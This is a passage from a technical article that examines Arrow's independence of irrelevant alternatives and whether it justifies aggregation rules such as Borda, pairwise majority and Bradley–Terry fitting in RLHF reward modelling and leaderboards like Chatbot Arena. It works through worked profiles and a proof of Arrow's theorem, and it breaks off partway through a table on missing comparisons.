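# Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives as a justification for aggregation rules in preference learning

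## Pairwise preferences, aggregation rules and axioms

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, most often between two options. Developers of large language models use it to train and rank chatbots. The choices come from many people and the output is a single ranking or scoring function, so every preference learning method contains an explicit or implicit rule for combining people's preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has compared such rules since the 1950s, largely by using axioms, which are short formal conditions that one might expect a good rule to meet.

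The best-known axiom is probably the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1951. It requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. People now use axioms from voting theory to argue for and against particular ways of training language models. To assess these arguments, a reader needs to know what the training methods do with people's answers.

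### From comparisons to scores

Language models usually learn from preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early and well-documented case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons, over some 33,000 prompts, to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. They then had the language model answer further prompts, scored its answers with the reward model, and adjusted the language model towards answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The contractors' opinions affect that last stage only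 through the score.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The most common, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the problem of combining people's preferences remains, because DPO replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one.

Leaderboards use the same kind of data. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and vote for the better answer. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. Users compare responses, but the scores are given to models. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, uses an open-source package built on the Bradley–Terry model for all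 its leaderboards.

The platform also chooses which models to compare. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that the platform changes its sampling weights as models are added and removed. Chiang and colleagues collected more votes on closely matched pairs because uncertainty was greatest there. They then weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so that the scores estimate what an even spread of pairings would have produced. Without a correction like this, a model's score could depend on which opponents the platform gave it.

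### Why disagreement matters

Fitting a reward model can also be interpreted as ordinary statistical estimation, with no voting involved. On this interpretation, each response has a true quality that each annotator perceives imperfectly. Disagreement is measurement error, so annotators are interchangeable. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, accept that the standard fitting procedure suits that situation. They object that people judging the behaviour of AI systems often differ because they hold different values or priorities, in which case the procedure has no common truth to recover.

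Suppose 58 of 100 annotators prefer response y to response x. If the disagreement is noise, the split is evidence that y is better, and more annotators will settle the question. But if the annotators want different things, adding more will only measure the split more precisely, and somebody will still have to decide how to act on it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when disagreement is inherent, reward modeling becomes a form of preference aggregation, whether or not its designers think of it that way.

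*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but harms poorer students a great deal. The reward model cannot represent the difference between the two groups' preferences because it never receives the annotator's income as an input.

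Agreement rates between labelers are hard to interpret as a measure of real disagreement in preference datasets. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the rate was 72%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Taking the majority label of three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This increase would be expected if many disagreements were slips, but it would also occur if most labelers had a stable taste that the researchers happened to share.

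Closer reading of the disputed items gives better evidence. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets and found that people disagreed over length, formatting, personal taste, and whether and how to refuse a request. These disagreements do not look like mistakes. However, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on a long line of survey research in which people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and argues for checking whether a label expresses a preference at all before asking how to aggregate it. This seems right, since no voting rule can recover a preference that nobody had, but the aggregation problem remains for the labels that pass the check. Separating the two kinds of label is also still difficult in practice, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) acknowledges.

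### Terms and an example

An *alternative* is one of the things to rank, such as a response to a prompt or a model on a leaderboard. An *annotator* is a person whose preferences go into the result, the equivalent of a voter. A *profile* is the list of every annotator's ranking of the alternatives. The *win fraction* of a over b, written p(a, b), is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. If nobody is indifferent, p(a, b) and p(b, a) add to 1. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile, or data drawn from it, and returns one collective ranking, list of scores or lottery (a set of probabilities for picking each alternative).

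Hardly any preference dataset contains a full profile, so in practice aggregation rules are applied to data drawn from one. MultiPref, one of the richer datasets, has 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two annotators judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without annotator identities. With enough comparison data, it is still possible to estimate the win fractions, which are all that most rules in current use need.

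In this artificial example, 100 annotators rank three responses, x, y and z, from best to worst. Profile B differs from profile A only in how the group of 42 ranks the responses.

| Number of annotators | Ranking in profile A | Ranking in profile B |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | x, z, y | x, y, z |
| 53 | y, x, z | y, x, z |
| 5 | z, y, x | z, y, x |

Counting heads gives the win fractions:

| Win fraction | Profile A | Profile B |
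|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| y over x | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| x over z | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| z over x | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| y over z | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| z over y | 0.47 | 0.05 |

In both profiles, the same 42 people prefer x to y and the same 58 prefer y to x. The profiles differ only in that the 42 rank z between x and y in profile A and last in profile B.

### Majority, Borda and Bradley–Terry

The *pairwise majority rule* ranks a above b when

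$$p(a,b) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The rule ranks y first, x second and z third in profile A, but it does not always produce a ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The majority preference is cyclic even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

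The *Borda score* of an alternative is its average win fraction against the others. With m alternatives,

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

For x in profile A this gives (0.42 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.685. The more familiar version awards points by position, from m − 1 for first place down to 0 for last, and gives the same ranking. In profile A, x gets two points from each of 42 people and one from each of 53, for a total of 137 out of 200, or 0.685 again. Some papers scale the score differently, which doesn't affect the ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), for instance, adds up the win fractions without dividing. Uneven pairing can change the ranking, because the average then gives more weight to the opponents that appear more often.

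The *Bradley–Terry model* starts from a different place. It posits a score r(a) for each alternative and makes the chance of preferring a to b a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Equal scores give each alternative an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an equivalent form in which each alternative has a positive strength, the exponential of its score. The chance of preferring a is a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

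To fit the scores, one picks those that make the recorded comparisons most probable, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss

$$L(r) = \sum_{(a,b)} \log\big(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}\big),$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons in which an annotator preferred a to b. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the preferred alternative is 2 points ahead, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. On a leaderboard each model has its own free score. In a reward model a neural network computes r from the text of the prompt and the response, so changing one score generally moves others too.

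With two alternatives, the model can fit the data exactly. If 58 of 100 annotators prefer y to x, the best fit puts y's score above x's by log(58/42), about 0.32. With three alternatives, an exact fit is usually impossible. To match the first two comparisons in profile A, y must score 0.32 above x, and x must score log(95/5), about 2.94, above z. The model then predicts that y beats z about 96% of the time, but the actual figure is 53%. No set of scores reproduces profile A, so the fitted scores are a compromise among the three comparisons. Fitting the model applies an aggregation rule that nobody explicitly chose. When each alternative's score can vary freely and every pair is compared equally often, this rule gives the same ranking as Borda.

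### When an axiom justifies a rule

Reasonable rules can each rank a different alternative first from the same data. In the 23-voter example of Conitzer and colleagues, the Borda count yields the order C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, yields A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which breaks the majority cycle by discarding its narrowest majority, yields B, C, A. The data alone don't determine which rule is right, so defenders of a rule often argue that it should be used because it satisfies a particular axiom. This argument succeeds only if the rule satisfies the axiom under the actual conditions of use, the axiom is worth satisfying there, and the axiom bears on the benefit that the defender claims.

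Proofs about an aggregation rule often concern an idealised version of it, so their results may not hold for the rule as used. For example, unanimity requires that if every annotator prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking places it higher. Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies unanimity when each response has its own free score and the data are complete. Ge and colleagues proved that it can fail to do so when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features of the response, a simplified picture of how real reward models work. The first result therefore does not establish that a trained reward model satisfies unanimity.

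An axiom's value depends on the application, so Conitzer and colleagues advise assessing it case by case. One of their examples is false-name-proofness, the property that nobody gains by taking part under several accounts, which is valuable in an online vote but pointless in a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. Even anonymity, the principle that swapping two voters' ballots should not change the result, is questionable when some annotators know far more about the subject than others.

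The link between the axiom and the claimed benefit is the easiest part to overlook, because the rule may satisfy the axiom, and the axiom may be desirable, even when the link is missing. Suppose three annotators rate a response on a scale from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so the average is 5. If the third annotator exaggerates and reports 0, the average falls to 4, closer to what that annotator wanted, while the median stays at 6. Both rules satisfy anonymity, so a developer who recommended the median for its resistance to exaggeration and cited its anonymity as the reason would be right about the median but would have given no reason to prefer it to the average.

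## What Arrow's condition requires

### Two profiles and one pair

Arrow's independence condition compares the results of an aggregation rule on two different profiles. Suppose every annotator ranks a and b the same way in both profiles, so that whoever prefers a to b in one also prefers a to b in the other. The rule must then rank a and b the same way in both, whatever the annotators think of the other alternatives. To write this formally, let R and R′ be profiles, let F be the rule, and let R restricted to {a, b} be what remains of R after crossing out every other alternative. For every pair a, b and any two profiles that F accepts,

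$$R|_{\{a,b\}} = R'|_{\{a,b\}} \;\Longrightarrow\; F(R)|_{\{a,b\}} = F(R')|_{\{a,b\}}.$$

This version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses, has become standard. (Duncan Luce's condition on individual choice probabilities has the same name but a different content.)

Profiles A and B are two such profiles for the pair x and y, because they differ only in where z is ranked. A rule that satisfies Arrow's condition must order x and y the same way in both profiles, whether it puts x above y, puts y above x, or ties them. A rule that puts x above y in one profile and y above x in the other violates the condition. Giving the same order in A and B doesn't prove that a rule satisfies the condition, because the condition covers every pair of profiles.

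Arrow's condition doesn't require the majority to win or annotators to count equally. A rule that copies annotator 7's ranking satisfies it, and so does a rule that returns the ranking x, y, z no matter what anyone prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a rule may also depend on features of the alternatives. For example, a developer could let a bare majority decide between two jokes but require a two-thirds majority to rank a risky piece of medical advice above a cautious one. Arrow's condition permits this because the only preferences that affect each comparison are those between the two responses being compared.

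### Changing preferences and deleting alternatives

People often explain the condition as the requirement that deleting an alternative should leave the order of the others unchanged. This is a different requirement, which I will call *deletion stability*, and I will not assume that the two are equivalent.

The confusion between the two requirements goes back to Arrow. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, a 1950 article that preceded his book, Arrow imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their ranked ballots. He argued that officials should cross the dead candidate's name off every ballot and count the rest, since otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. In this example the set of candidates changes and the voters' preferences stay the same, whereas Arrow's formal condition keeps the set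 of alternatives fixed and changes the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example apparently fails to illustrate the condition, and notes that scholars still disagree about whether Arrow mixed up two conditions.

Arrow's numerical example also involves deleting a candidate. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. First to fourth place earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so x gets 10 points, z gets 8, y gets 7 and w gets 5. If y drops out and the three remaining places earn 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie on 7.

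The officials could instead remove y from the result and keep the old points, so that x still beats z by 10 to 8. Deletion can then never change the order of the other candidates. However, the old points still depend on where voters ranked y. If the first two voters had put y last instead of second, x and z would have tied on 10, even though no voter's preference between x and z would have changed. This way of counting therefore satisfies deletion stability but violates Arrow's condition. When leaderboard operators retire a model, they can likewise either refit the scores without its comparisons or keep the old scores.

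Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, state the two ideas as separate axioms. They call the available alternatives the menu. Their independence axiom requires that the ranking of the menu not depend on preferences about anything outside it, which holds when officials recount shortened ballots. Their menu independence axiom requires that removing alternatives not change the order of the rest, which holds when officials keep the old points. Together, these axioms imply the pairwise condition, because menu independence lets us remove everything except a and b without changing their order, and independence then requires that order to depend only on preferences between a and b. Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow implicitly assumed menu independence, because he had society rank all conceivable alternatives once and then choose the highest one available.

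If a rule always works from shortened ballots, deletion stability implies Arrow's condition by the same argument. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) presents the two as equivalent, but the converse needs an extra assumption. For example, a rule could follow the majority when there are two alternatives and copy annotator 1 when there are three or more. This rule satisfies Arrow's condition on every fixed set, but deleting z from {x, y, z} can reverse the order of x and y. The two conditions are equivalent when the rule decides between any a and b by the same test, regardless of the other alternatives.

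This counterexample is contrived. Arrow's theorem implies that any other counterexample that meets his remaining conditions on two alternatives and satisfies unanimity on longer lists must also let one person decide the longer lists. The more practical danger is a rule that keeps using old ballots or scores after an alternative is deleted. Such a rule can look stable under deletion while still depending on people's opinions of the deleted alternative.

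### Majority rule and the Condorcet cycle

Pairwise majority rule satisfies Arrow's condition, because ordering a and b only requires counting how many people prefer each to the other. It puts y above x by 58 to 42 in both profile A and profile B. Its weakness is the kind of cycle that appeared in the 23-voter example. The smallest such cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, needs only three annotators:

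| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z |
| 2 | y, z, x |
| 3 | z, x, y |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer x to y, annotators 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer z to x. Each alternative loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no majority ranking.

Calling this a three-way tie conflicts with independence and unanimity. If x and y tie here, independence requires them to tie whenever annotators 1 and 3 prefer x to y and annotator 2 prefers y to x. Likewise, y and z must tie whenever annotators 1 and 2 prefer y to z and annotator 3 prefers z to y. Now suppose annotator 1 ranks x > y > z, annotator 2 ranks y > x > z, and annotator 3 ranks x > z > y. Both conditions hold, so x ties with y and y ties with z. In a consistent ranking, x must then tie with z. But all three annotators prefer x to z, so unanimity requires x to rank above z.

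### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that other repairs fail too. His theorem combines the independence condition with four others:

- The rule accepts every possible profile (unrestricted domain).
- The rule always returns a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every annotator prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b (unanimity).
- No annotator is a dictator, meaning someone whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference in every profile.

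No aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of annotators, though majority rule satisfies them all when there are only two alternatives. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle every possible profile of rankings. Even three annotators ranking three alternatives can produce 2,197 profiles, because each annotator has 13 possible rankings if ties are allowed. Arrow imposed this condition because people often have to choose a rule before they know anyone's preferences.

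The list of conditions has changed slightly since 1950. Instead of unanimity, Arrow originally required that raising an alternative in people's rankings never count against it, and that no collective preference be fixed in advance. He derived unanimity from these two requirements and independence.

#### A proof by decisive groups

The following proof shows that any rule has a dictator if it always returns a ranking and satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence. It uses the two steps in *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022), first showing that a group's power over one pair spreads to every pair, and then that the group can always shrink.

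A group G is *decisive* for a over b if the collective ranking puts a above b whenever everyone in G prefers a to b, regardless of the others' preferences. G is *weakly decisive* for a over b if the collective ranking puts a above b whenever everyone in G prefers a to b and everyone outside G prefers b to a. A dictator is a group of one that is decisive for every pair.

**Spreading.** Suppose G is weakly decisive for a over b, and let c be any third alternative. Take any profile in which everyone in G prefers a to c. Without changing anyone's order of a and c, place b between them for members of G and above both for everyone else.

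In the new profile, the collective ranking has a above b, because G is weakly decisive for that pair and everyone outside G prefers b to a. It has b above c by unanimity, so it must also have a above c. Nobody's preference between a and c changed when b moved, so independence requires a to be above c in the original profile too. Since the original profile could be any in which G prefers a to c, G is decisive for a over c.

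A similar argument shows that G is decisive for c over b. Take any profile in which everyone in G prefers c to b, and move a between them for members of G and below both for everyone else. The collective ranking then has c above a by unanimity and a above b by weak decisiveness, so c is above b. Moving a did not change how anyone ranks b and c relative to each other, so by independence c is also above b in the original profile.

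Repeating the two arguments with the alternatives in different roles covers every pair. For instance, a group that is decisive for a over c is also decisive for b over c, and therefore for b over a. So a group that is weakly decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs.

**Shrinking.** Suppose G is decisive and has at least two members. Split it into two non-empty groups, G₁ and G₂, and consider this profile:

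| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | a, b, c |
| G₂ | b, c, a |
| Everyone else | c, a, b |

This is Condorcet's cycle with groups in place of individuals. Everyone in G prefers b to c, so the collective ranking puts b above c. Either it also puts a above c, or it does not.

If the collective ranking places a above c, it agrees with G₁ against everyone else. By independence, it must also place a above c in every other profile where G₁ prefers a to c and everyone else prefers c to a. G₁ is therefore weakly decisive for a over c, and by the spreading argument it is decisive for every pair.

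If a is not above c, then c is at least level with a. Since b is above c, b is also above a. Only G₂ prefers b to a, so the same reasoning shows that G₂ is decisive for every pair. Either way, a smaller group than G is decisive.

By unanimity, the group of all annotators is decisive. Since the number of annotators is finite, repeatedly shrinking this group must end with a single person, who is a dictator. The proof places no limit on how unusual the dictator's preferences may be.

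In both steps, independence extends the result from one specially built profile to every profile with the same preferences on that pair. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* calls the spread of power from one pair to the others a contagion property. Without independence, the spread would stop. The collective ranking might put a above c in the built profile partly because of where people had placed b, so we could not infer the same ranking for profiles in which they placed b elsewhere.

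### Restricting preferences

No rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, so anyone choosing a rule has to give up at least one. One option is to weaken independence. Eric Maskin, for example, lets the order of two alternatives also depend on how many other alternatives people rank between them. Another option is to keep independence and drop unrestricted domain, on the grounds that some combinations of preferences will never occur.

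The best-known restriction is to *single-peaked* preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the alternatives along a line so that every annotator has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose three responses differ only in length:

| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | short, medium, long |
| 2 | long, medium, short |
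| 3 | medium, long, short |

The medium response beats each of the others by two votes to one, and the long response beats the short one by the same margin, so the majority ranking is medium, long, short. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority always gives a ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The top alternative is the favourite of the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters' favourites on either side. Here the median voter is annotator 3.

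With three alternatives, single-peaked preferences prevent a Condorcet cycle because nobody ranks the middle alternative last. In Condorcet's example, each alternative is last for somebody. Profile B is single-peaked, with y in the middle, because none of its 100 annotators ranks y last. Profile A is not single-peaked on any line, since 42 people rank y last, 53 rank z last and five rank x last. Pairwise majority still returns a ranking in profile A, so single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding a cycle.

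When the number of annotators is even, ties can make the group's ranking inconsistent. Suppose one person ranks the responses medium, long, short and another ranks them short, medium, long. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line from short to long. The short response ties with each of the others, so in a consistent ranking medium and long would tie too, but both people prefer medium to long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's solution, which is to add the ranking of a "phantom" voter to make the number odd. The phantom's ranking must be single-peaked on the same line, and it must stay the same in every profile so that independence still holds.

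This way out seems unlikely to work for language model responses in general. The disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* concerned several features, and responses that differ in all of them have no obvious order along a single line. It could work for a narrow question, such as how formal a reply should be, if annotators care about no other difference between the responses.

### Giving up a transitive output

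A developer could also keep pairwise majority and accept that it sometimes returns a cycle. This is awkward for training a reward model, because numerical scores cannot form a cycle. If x scores higher than y and y scores higher than z, then x must score higher than z.

A cycle also makes the final choice depend on the order of comparison. Suppose a developer compares two of the responses in Condorcet's example, keeps the one the majority prefers, and compares it with the third. Starting with x and y leaves x, which then loses to z. Starting with y and z leaves y, which then loses to x. The response left until last always wins. Arrow later defended transitivity partly because it prevents the final choice from depending on the path taken to reach it.

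A milder option is to require transitivity only for strict preferences. If a is above b and b is above c, then a must be above c, but a may tie with b and b with c without a tying with c. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. However, Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that meets all these conditions is an oligarchy, in which some group gets its way whenever its members all agree, and each member can block any strict collective preference that goes against their own.

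The group could contain all 100 annotators, but then almost any disagreement would produce a tie. In profiles A and B, no preference is unanimous, so x, y and z would all tie in both, even though 95 people prefer x to z. A smaller group would produce fewer ties but exclude more people from power, and a group of one is a dictatorship. This doesn't look like a promising way to combine a large population's preferences.

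### Ratings and comparisons between people

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it leaves out how strongly each person prefers one alternative to another and how the strength of one person's preference compares with another's. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up different people's utilities, so he saw no use for information about strength. Sen later extended the framework by giving each annotator i a numerical utility uᵢ(a) for each alternative a, which lets us ask which part of the missing information matters.

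Suppose first that the numbers measure strength for each person separately, but nobody can compare them between people. Each person's scale then has an arbitrary zero and unit, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales for temperature. Replacing an annotator's utilities with

$$u_i'(a) = \alpha_i u_i(a) + \beta_i, \qquad \alpha_i > 0,$$

changes nothing meaningful, and the collective ranking must stay the same even if every annotator's scale changes in a different way. The independence condition now requires that the order of a and b depend only on people's utilities for a and b.

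Sen proved that using these extra numbers does not avoid the impossibility. Suppose an annotator gives x a 9 and y a 2. Dividing both numbers by 7 and adding 33/7 turns them into 6 and 5, which represent the same preference, so the only usable information in the two numbers is that x is higher. A third alternative would add information. If z has a utility of 1, the gap between x and y is seven times the gap between y and z, and this ratio stays the same under any change of scale. But independence prevents the rule from using z to order x and y. The order must therefore depend only on who prefers which, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

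One might try to make people's utilities comparable by rescaling them so that each person's favourite alternative gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. The rescaled utilities are then added up. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule. One sets 0 and 1 at each person's worst and best alternatives on the menu, so removing an alternative can change the order of the others. The other uses the worst and best of all possible alternatives, so the order can depend on preferences about alternatives outside the menu. Both can violate the pairwise condition, because a change in someone's opinion of their worst alternative can change how much their preference between two others counts.

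Ratings help when people share a scale, so that a 6 from one annotator means roughly the same as a 6 from another. Suppose two annotators give x a 6 and y a 5. Here are two possible ratings from a third annotator, who prefers y in both cases:

| Third annotator's ratings | Average for x | Average for y |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 10 | 4.00 | 6.67 |
| x = 5, y = 6 | 5.67 | 5.33 |

The average puts y first in one case and x first in the other, although each annotator ranks x and y the same way in both. Averaging therefore violates Arrow's original condition, but it satisfies the version for ratings, because the order of x and y depends only on the ratings of those two responses. Using shared ratings is consistent with Arrow's theorem, since it replaces the theorem's independence condition with a weaker one that lets the rule use more information about the same pair.

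The shared scale can consist of words such as "good" and "poor", as long as people use them in a common way. It need not measure exact differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking alternatives by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of annotators is odd. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this approach into a voting method called majority judgment. However, Michael Morreau showed that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding each grade, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

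This way out isn't available with pairwise comparison data, because each annotator records only which response is better. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores doesn't recover each annotator's ratings, since it pools everyone's choices into one score per response. A developer would have to collect ratings directly and give annotators clear standards for assigning them. Even then, some annotators might give the best response on the screen a 10 and the worst a 0. Adding a terrible response could then raise their ratings of the others by different amounts, and so change the collective order of two responses, neither of which had changed.

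## Testing common aggregation rules against Arrow's condition

Two profiles are enough to show that an aggregation rule violates Arrow's condition if each person ranks two alternatives the same way in both profiles but the rule orders them differently. A change from a tie to a strict preference counts. To look for a violation, one can start with any profile and move the other alternatives up or down in people's rankings, leaving each person's preference between the two unchanged. If the rule still orders the two the same way, the test is inconclusive. Showing that a rule satisfies the condition requires a general argument that it orders every pair using only people's preferences between those two, as pairwise majority does.

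Arrow's theorem predicts many of the results, because any rule that meets his other conditions must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. The test is still useful because the profiles that cause a reversal show what else the rule depends on. A developer can run a version of it on real data by keeping every recorded comparison between two responses, changing the answers to some comparisons that involve other responses, and refitting the scores to see whether the two switch order. Removing those other comparisons would test deletion stability instead.

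### Borda

Profiles A and B show that Borda violates Arrow's condition. The same 58 people prefer y to x in both profiles, but Borda ranks x and y differently. In profile A, x gets 137 points, y gets 111 and z gets 52, so x ranks above y. In profile B, x still gets 137 points, but y gets 153 and z gets 10, so y ranks above x.

The result reverses because each annotator gives x or y a lead of one point for every place they rank it above the other. In profile A, 42 annotators rank x two places above y and 58 rank y one place above x, so x leads by 84 − 58 = 26 points. In profile B, the 42 rank x only one place above y, so x trails by 58 − 42 = 16 points.

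Under the Borda count, the other alternatives have more influence when the list is longer. Suppose 100 people rank ten responses. If 89 of them rank y immediately above x, y gains 89 points over x. If the other 11 rank x first and y last, x gains 99 points over y and finishes 10 points ahead.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates Borda's failure with five people choosing between colours. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue. When green joins the list, the three rank it last, but the two rank it between red and blue, and red then beats blue by 7 points to 6. This example adds an alternative, so strictly speaking it tests deletion stability. To turn it into a test of Arrow's condition, keep green on the list throughout and start with all five people ranking it last. Blue then beats red by 8 points to 7, and moving green up in two rankings reverses the order.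 (The paper recommends maximal lotteries instead, which return probabilities rather than a ranking and so need a different version of the test.)

### Why Bradley–Terry scores follow Borda

A short proof shows that a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking as a points system when every alternative has its own free score and annotators compare every pair equally often.

Suppose n annotators each compare every pair. The best-fitting scores minimise the logistic loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each score must be zero. For alternative a, the derivative is

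$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)} = n\sum_{b\neq a}\Big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)-p(a,b)\Big].$$

Setting it to zero gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)=\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

The left side is a's total win fraction, (m − 1)B(a), and the right side is the total that the fitted model predicts. The fitted model must therefore match each alternative's total, even if it mispredicts individual pairs.

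Now add ½ to both sides. Since σ(0) = ½, this has the same effect as including a comparison of a with itself on the right side, which becomes

$$f\big(r(a)\big), \qquad \text{where } f(t)=\sum_{b}\sigma\big(t-r(b)\big)$$

and the sum now runs over every alternative, including a. The function f is the same for every alternative, and it always increases with t. An alternative with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

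Halpern and colleagues give a version of this proof and trace its history. Ernst Zermelo derived the equation setting actual wins equal to predicted wins in 1929, while working on chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. They all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

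Fitting the two profiles confirms the result. Only differences between scores matter, so the table sets z's score to 0.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A, Borda points | 137 | 111 | 52 |
| Profile A, Bradley–Terry score | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Profile B, Borda points | 137 | 153 | 10 |
| Profile B, Bradley–Terry score | 2.81 | 3.10 | 0 |

In profile A, x leads y by about 0.38, but in profile B it trails by about 0.29. Bradley–Terry fitting therefore fails Arrow's condition on the same two profiles as Borda.

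The fit to profile A misses every pair by a wide margin. It predicts that 59% of people prefer x to y, when only 42% do, and that 78% prefer x to z, when 95% do. These two errors cancel, so x's predicted total of 0.59 + 0.78 = 1.37 matches the data. Profile B is much closer to the model's assumptions, and each prediction is within one percentage point of the true figure.

Training can amplify the reversal. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β lets training move the language model further from its starting point. Profiles A and B differ only in where 42 people rank z, but with β = 10, scores from profile A multiply the odds of x against y by about 44, while scores from profile B multiply the odds of y against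 x by about 19.

The proof assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite, but they aren't always. If every annotator prefers a to every other response, the loss keeps falling as a's score rises, so no finite score is best. A small penalty on the squared scores keeps the best-fitting scores finite. It also adds another increasing term to f, so the ranking still follows Borda.

### Uneven and missing comparisons

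Developers rarely compare every pair of responses equally often. The proof by Halpern and colleagues covers the case where some responses are drawn more often than others, but both responses in each comparison come from the same distribution. The fitted scores then follow a weighted Borda score, which counts each opponent in proportion to how often it appears.

In profile A, this makes the order of x and y depend on the sampling. Let w be the share of draws that produce z, and count any draw of the same response twice as a tie. The weighted Borda score of x minus that of y is

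$$0.42\,w-0.08\,(1-w),$$

which is positive only when w is above 0.16. If z makes up a third of the draws, x ranks above y. If it makes up a tenth, y ranks above x, even though no annotator has changed their mind about anything. Adding near-duplicates of a response can shift these weights in the same way.

On many platforms, different alternatives also face different opponents. Each alternative's predicted wins under the fitted model still equal its actual wins, but the predictions are now summed over a different set of opponents for each alternative. The function f therefore differs between alternatives, so their scores need not follow their average win fractions. This can be useful, because an alternative that wins half its comparisons against strong opponents probably deserves a higher score than one that wins half against weak opponents. But when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry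 model, the choice of opponents can also decide the ranking.

Profile A again makes a good example. Suppose the developer collects many comparisons for only two of the three pairs. The model can fit both win fractions exactly, and the ranking depends entirely on which pair is missing:

| Pairs compared | Fitted leads | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| x with y, x with z | y over x by 0.32, x over z by 2.94 | y, x, z |
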